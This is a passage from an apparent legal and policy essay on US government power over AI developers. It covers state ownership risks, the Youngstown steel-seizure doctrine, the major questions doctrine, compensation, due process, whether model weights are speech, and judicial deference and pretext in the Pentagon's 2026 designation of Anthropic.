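The most serious objection to state ownership is that it would concentrate power in the presidency. A president already commands the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. If the government also owned the most capable AI, the president's appointees could decide how to train it, which requests it refuses, who may use it and what the public learns about it. When private companies supply the AI, people outside the government make at least some of these decisions. Americans learned about the dispute over domestic surveillance partly because Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and say so publicly, whereas an employee of a secret government project could go to prison for doing the same.

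Public ownership of an AI company concentrates power more dangerously than public ownership of a railway, because a president who wanted to use AI to spy on political opponents would need fewer people's help. Automating AI research would make a government takeover easier and would also leave fewer researchers who could protest by quitting.

Defenders of public ownership can reply that private control also concentrates power, in a few unelected executives, and that Congress could defund a public project. This is a good argument against letting one company dominate AI. But the executives compete with each other and have no army, while a state project would give the most capable models to the person who already commands the army. Elections and budgets are also weak checks on a program that voters, and perhaps most of Congress, don't know about.

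Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her paper, though she says it deserves serious attention and notes that a handful of companies already pose this risk. Some of her proposals would still help address it. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, and the project would need the board's approval before training a much larger model or using a new one in its research. The most consequential decisions would require more than a simple majority. She suggests drawing on the boards that oversee nuclear safety, whose members the president appoints with the Senate's approval. On one of these boards, no party may hold more than three of the five seats.

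Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety, to keep it from becoming too powerful. She also proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers, a channel for staff to object anonymously and get a decision, and possibly a special inspector general. The project would also prepare for a group of insiders trying to seize power, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention.

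These measures protect better against a reckless laboratory than against a president who abuses a model that works perfectly. The board would probably have no say if a president used the model to spy on opponents, because that is not a technical fault. Military intervention would not protect against a seizure of power by the person who commands the military. Congress could partly address these weaknesses by letting the inspector general see how officials use the model and by requiring court approval before they use it to search Americans' data. Keeping several independent developers would also help, because a president would need at least one of them to cooperate. However, most of the Pentagon's suppliers have already agreed to any lawful use of their models.

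## The limits of national security authority

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the American steel industry to keep the armed forces supplied. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that he had to give it back. American courts still start with that ruling when they review action a president has taken against a company in the name of national security.

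The steelworkers' union and the companies could not agree on wages, and the union had called a strike. Hours before it was due to begin, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills. The companies' managers kept running them, but under Sawyer's orders. Truman's readiness argument was better than most of those officials made about AI in 2026, because the military needed steel for shells and tanks, and nearly the whole industry was about to stop at once.

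In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed the seizure. Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 and decided against it. The court did not find that Truman had exaggerated the danger of a strike. A government can therefore lack the legal power to take something even when its military needs it.

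Lawyers today rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who as attorney general had defended the seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941. Jackson wrote that commanding the armed forces does not make a president commander of the country's industries. He sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about them:

- **Authorized:** the president has his own powers plus whatever Congress can give him, and a court will rarely stop him.
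- **Silent:** Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, so the president has only his own. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances.
- **Contrary:** Congress has ruled the act out, expressly or by implication. The president wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't take away.

The steel seizure went against what Congress had decided. Later courts have treated the categories as points on a scale, and most measures against AI companies fall between two of them.

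| Measure | Likely category | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase terms | Authorized | Congress gives the Pentagon money and lets it choose suppliers |
| Exclusion from Pentagon systems | Authorized, if officials meet the conditions | Two statutes allow it |
| Ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company | Contrary | Congress granted a much narrower power |
| Order to serve the military first | Authorized | The Defense Production Act provides for it |
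| Order to drop a usage policy | Authorized or silent | The Act's wording is broad but doesn't mention usage terms |
| Order to retrain a model | Silent, perhaps contrary | The Act doesn't clearly cover products a company doesn't make |
| Export control on weights | Authorized | Congress has provided for controls on emerging technology |
| Export control on remote use | Silent | A bill to add this power has passed only the House |
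| Voluntary review before release | Authorized or silent | It needs little power as long as companies can refuse |
| Compulsory review before release | Silent | Congress is still considering bills |
| Seizure of a company | Contrary | Congress let an earlier power to requisition property lapse |

The last row refers to the Defense Production Act, which originally let presidents requisition property for defense. That part of the Act expired in 1953. A court could read the lapse as a refusal by Congress to grant that power, much as the justices read Congress's decision in 1947.

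A company can't use *Youngstown* against every official who misreads a statute, though. Anthropic relied on it to challenge Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude, and this was the one claim it lost outright in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Lin noted that under a 1994 precedent, a claim that a president went beyond a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim. Anthropic had mentioned several purchasing laws only in passing. A company in its position will usually do better suing the agency that carries out the order.

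### Clear words for large powers

Even when a president can point to a statute, its wording may be too vague to authorize the action. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic and political importance. The doctrine rests partly on the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to make laws, and partly on the common-sense view that legislators seldom grant a huge power in a minor phrase.

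The U.S. Supreme Court tested the doctrine on an emergency law in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Trump relied on those two words to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. No earlier president had read the Act to allow tariffs. The court ruled in February that it does not authorize them.

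Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies and quoted Jackson's warning from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Three more agreed that the tariffs were illegal but thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough to reach that result, and the three dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. Roberts also stressed that the power to tax belongs to Congress alone, and he accepted that Congress may mean to give a president "substantial authority and flexibility" in national security. The tariff ruling is therefore only modest help to an AI company.

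How much a national security justification helps officials depends on the size of the power they claim. The Supreme Court has refused to find authority for canceling $430 billion of student debt or for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. Requiring a license for every frontier model might be a comparably large claim of power. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that the major questions doctrine would require Congress to pass a new law before any agency could run such a licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

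An order to remove one clause from one $200 million contract is a much smaller matter, even if it is important to the company. The doctrine therefore protects the industry from a general rule better than it protects one developer from an official who targets it. That seems backward if the aim is to prevent abuse, since a general rule at least treats rivals alike.

The tariff ruling also leaves the rest of the 1977 Act in place. The Act lets a president "prevent or prohibit" exports of property in which foreigners have an interest, so a president could try to use it to keep a model from foreign users. But the Act exempts information and informational materials, and judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block Trump's first restrictions on TikTok. A model's answers closely resemble informational materials, though its weights may not.

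### Paying for what the state takes

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation", so that one owner doesn't bear the cost of something that benefits the whole country. The rule also applies in wartime. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years, and the Supreme Court held in 1949 that it owed the owner for lost customers as well as for the building and machines. A government that ran an AI company for the length of a war would owe similar compensation, because the company's users would have moved to its rivals.

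If the government copies a developer's model weights, the developer still has the original, unlike the owner of a seized business. But the weights are valuable largely because nobody else has them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may have to pay if it discloses a secret it had promised to keep. On that reasoning, the compensation owed would depend heavily on what officials did with the copy. If they kept it on a classified network, the developer would lose control over some uses and perhaps a customer. If they passed it to a competitor, the developer could lose most of its business.

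Courts rarely require the government to compensate a seller when it bans the sale of a dangerous product, and they would almost certainly not require compensation for an 18-day suspension like the one on Fable 5. A company that has to fill an order under the Defense Production Act gets paid for it, so it could dispute only the price.

The compensation rule also strengthens the argument for involving Congress. Justice William Douglas reasoned in the steel case that only Congress can authorize a seizure because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it. No president could pay for a leading AI company from an existing budget.

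### Notice and a chance to answer

The government must generally give people a hearing before it takes away their liberty or property. Harm to a person's reputation alone doesn't trigger this right. In 1971 the Supreme Court considered a Wisconsin law that let officials post a notice naming someone as an excessive drinker and forbidding shops to sell that person liquor. It held that the person was entitled to a hearing because the notice combined public disgrace with the loss of a legal right. Judge Lin relied on this case when she ruled that Anthropic had a right to be heard.

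Courts decide how much of a hearing someone is owed by weighing the person's interest, the government's interest, and the chance that a better procedure would prevent a mistake. Before officials label an organization a security risk, D.C. Circuit precedents require them to give it notice, hand over the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply, unless they can show a particular need for speed. The standard example is freezing a terrorist group's money, which would disappear if the group were warned.

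A newly discovered jailbreak could justify acting first, at least for a few days. Urgency is harder to see in a usage policy that the Pentagon had long accepted, although the D.C. Circuit found it there. An informal request, like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, is hard to challenge on these grounds because officials have not formally taken anything away.

A company that wins on procedural grounds may gain little. In August, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors in the listing of a firm as a "Chinese military company", so it left the listing in place and sent the matter back to the Pentagon. Officials there can hear the company's objections and reach the same decision, with a stronger record to support it.

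### Whether weights and training are speech

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Under the export controls on encryption, he needed a license to publish the program or discuss it freely at conferences. He sued, arguing that the license requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before speaking. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech.

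A district judge agreed with Bernstein in 1996 that software can be speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for him on source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. Mark and Scher therefore warn that *Bernstein* does not bind any court. They also read the panel's opinion as denying protection to object code, the form a machine runs, but the panel left that question open.

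Other judges disagreed about how much protection code deserves. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code, and in 1996 a judge in Washington rejected his First Amendment challenge. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that source code is protected speech but added that security concerns could still justify restricting it, so establishing that code is speech would not have been enough to end the controls.

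Model weights resemble object code more than source code, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read and their purpose is to make a machine do something. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. This conclusion supports the strict controls they favor on dangerous AI, but it also follows from the emphasis in *Bernstein* on communication between people. The best reply is that a music file is also a string of unreadable numbers, and banning the file would ban the song. That reply depends on a model being more like a recording than an engine, and a model is somewhat like both.

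*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is good advice for a legislator who wants the law to survive a court challenge. The Supreme Court's 1965 ruling on film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*, is a useful model. It required censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and bear the burden of proof there. Of the current proposals for AI, Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to this, because the government would need a judge's approval before it could block a model. The secret framework for reviewing models has no known safeguard of this kind.

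Secrecy orders on AI research would face a stricter test than licenses for models. According to Mark and Scher, the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to withhold their methods for attacking widely used cryptography. Officials would have had nearly the strongest possible case for a secrecy order if either company had insisted on publishing, but they would have a very weak case for an order against a paper on making models learn faster.

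A developer might also argue that its training choices are speech. Courts protect a newspaper's decisions about what to print, and in 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to publish replies from candidates they had criticized. When Anthropic teaches Claude to respect privacy and political freedom, it is arguably making similar decisions about what its product will express. If so, an order to train those values out would be compelled speech.

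This argument is fairly strong if officials want a model to write propaganda, but much weaker if they want it to guide a drone, because steering a drone doesn't communicate anything to anyone. The argument could also backfire. The D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei's view that training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality", and used such evidence to show why the Pentagon might fear that Claude would refuse a task. Stronger proof that a model carries its developer's values makes it easier for a military to say that it doesn't want those values in its weapons.

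### The case for deference

The D.C. Circuit's April order declining to suspend Anthropic's exclusion illustrates why judges defer to the government on national security. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war. Judges have reason to give the military risk more weight, because a failed air defense can't be undone, while a company can often earn back money it wrongly lost.

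Judges also know less about security threats than officials do. An intelligence analyst may have followed a threat for years, while a judge relies on what the lawyers file. Much of the evidence is secret, and it may consist of fragments that are hard to interpret without background knowledge. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a shipyard worker who was denied a security clearance. Deciding whether to grant a clearance means predicting what a person might do, and the court held that an outside board was not qualified to second-guess that prediction.

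The point about prediction matters for AI because nobody can prove that a developer will tamper with a model that doesn't exist yet. If judges demanded proof, officials could act only after the damage was done. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court went further, upholding restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries after asking little more than whether the policy was plausibly related to a security goal.

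A judge who pauses a wartime measure just to study it may in effect abolish it, because the fighting can end before the final ruling. The main bombing campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, whereas Lin's preliminary injunction had been in force for more than five months when she issued her final ruling. Voters also can't remove a federal judge, though they can punish the president if the secretary he appointed turns out to be wrong.

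The judges in Anthropic's appeal weighed these points very differently. At the argument in May, Judge Rao seemed reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon's view of the risk, while Judge Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. In the final opinion, Judge Katsas treated balancing the risks of a new technology as part of the secretary's job.

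### The case for review

Secrecy can protect officials from embarrassment as well as protect real secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber asked for the accident report. The government said that releasing it would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report without any judge reading it, though a judge could have checked the claim in an afternoon. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and, by most accounts, contained no important military secrets.

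The argument from expertise also applies only to judgments that use expertise. A judge may be unable to assess how much a hidden flaw in Claude would endanger a mission, but she can still check whether a memorandum is dated after the decision it supposedly justifies. She can read secret evidence in private, though none of the government's record in Lin's court was secret.

The government has also used security powers as punishment in other cases. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* describes executive orders that suspended security clearances and restricted contracts at law firms that had represented the president's opponents. District judges permanently blocked the orders. Another judge restored the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, after finding that officials had revoked it in retaliation for his work. The judges could rule on these cases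 without deciding who in general deserves a clearance.

Any power the courts allow one president will pass to the next. Suppose a later administration wants much stricter safeguards on military AI, and a developer refuses to add them. The new defense secretary could say the refusal makes the developer's models a danger to military systems and exclude the company under the same statute. Some people who cheered Anthropic's exclusion would presumably object to this one, though it would rest on the same precedent.

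Courts have the most reason to defer to military officials when those officials decide what their own forces use, because soldiers may die if a judge wrongly forces a commander to rely on software he distrusts. They have the least reason to defer when officials decide what happens to a company outside the military. Wrongly letting the housing finance regulator keep using Claude, for example, would have very little effect on the military.

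### Signs of pretext

A pretext is a stated reason that isn't the official's real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court rejected this explanation because the record showed that he had wanted the question before he found that reason for it. Just Security proposes applying the same scrutiny to punitive security measures. A judge would ask whether the measure is an operational choice or a legal sanction, whether it fits the stated risk, and whether the record supports the explanation.

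That is a sensible test, but excluding a supplier can be both an operational choice and a sanction. It determines what runs on the Pentagon's computers and signals to every other customer that the supplier is dangerous. Judges will therefore need more specific signs, each of which can mislead.

The day after the formal designation, Michael was still trying to close a deal with Anthropic. That is consistent with a fear of the contract terms but not with a fear of sabotage. A judge should therefore require officials to commit to one stated reason before comparing it with their conduct.

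**Reasons written after the decision.** Officials are allowed to prefer an outcome before they study a question, as the Supreme Court accepted in a 2022 immigration case. The agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering its policy, while Michael wrote his memorandum in one business day. Paperwork often comes late in real emergencies too, so late reasons are a stronger sign when officials had time to write them sooner, as they did with Claude.

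A measure broader than the danger is probably the most useful sign of pretext, since a judge can compare the measure with the risk without guessing at motives. But haste and clumsy rules also make measures too broad. The June 12 directive cut off Americans mainly because of the deemed export rule. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive once Anthropic had improved its safeguards, which is roughly how officials behave when they believe in the danger.

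The Pentagon excluded only Anthropic, and the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5, although rival models posed much the same risk in both cases. In June, officials may not have known about the similar risk on the first day, but by the second week they had less of an excuse.

Lin gave considerable weight to the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an action is lawful. The Ninth Circuit has also discounted stray hostile remarks, in a case about a presidential order that had a legitimate security purpose and contained no retaliatory language. Insults are the easiest sign of retaliation for a more careful administration to avoid, so a test that relied on them would mostly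 lead officials to post less.

Judged by these signs, the designation of Anthropic looks at least partly like a pretext, and the ban on its other business looks much more like one. The June directive looks more like an overreaction to a danger that officials believed was real. Truman's seizure shows hardly any of the signs. He gave his reason in the order, took the mills that the strike would have closed, and reported to Congress the next day. He still lost because he had no legal power to seize the mills, even for an honest reason.

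### What Congress could change

Congress could remove many of these obstacles by authorizing the president to make a developer supply a model without its usage policy, to require licenses for releases, or even to take over a developer. It would still have to provide for payment and a fair hearing, and it could not let officials punish a company for criticizing them. If model weights or training turn out to be protected speech, a licensing law would need stronger safeguards but would probably still be possible.

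Within days of losing in court, Truman asked Congress for the power to seize the steel mills. Congress refused, and the strike lasted 53 days. Its members had to judge whether a wartime steel shortage was worse than letting presidents take over an industry, which the Court could not decide for them. If Congress considered similar powers over AI companies, it would have to make the same kind of judgment, and a court would review only whether Congress had stayed within the Constitution.
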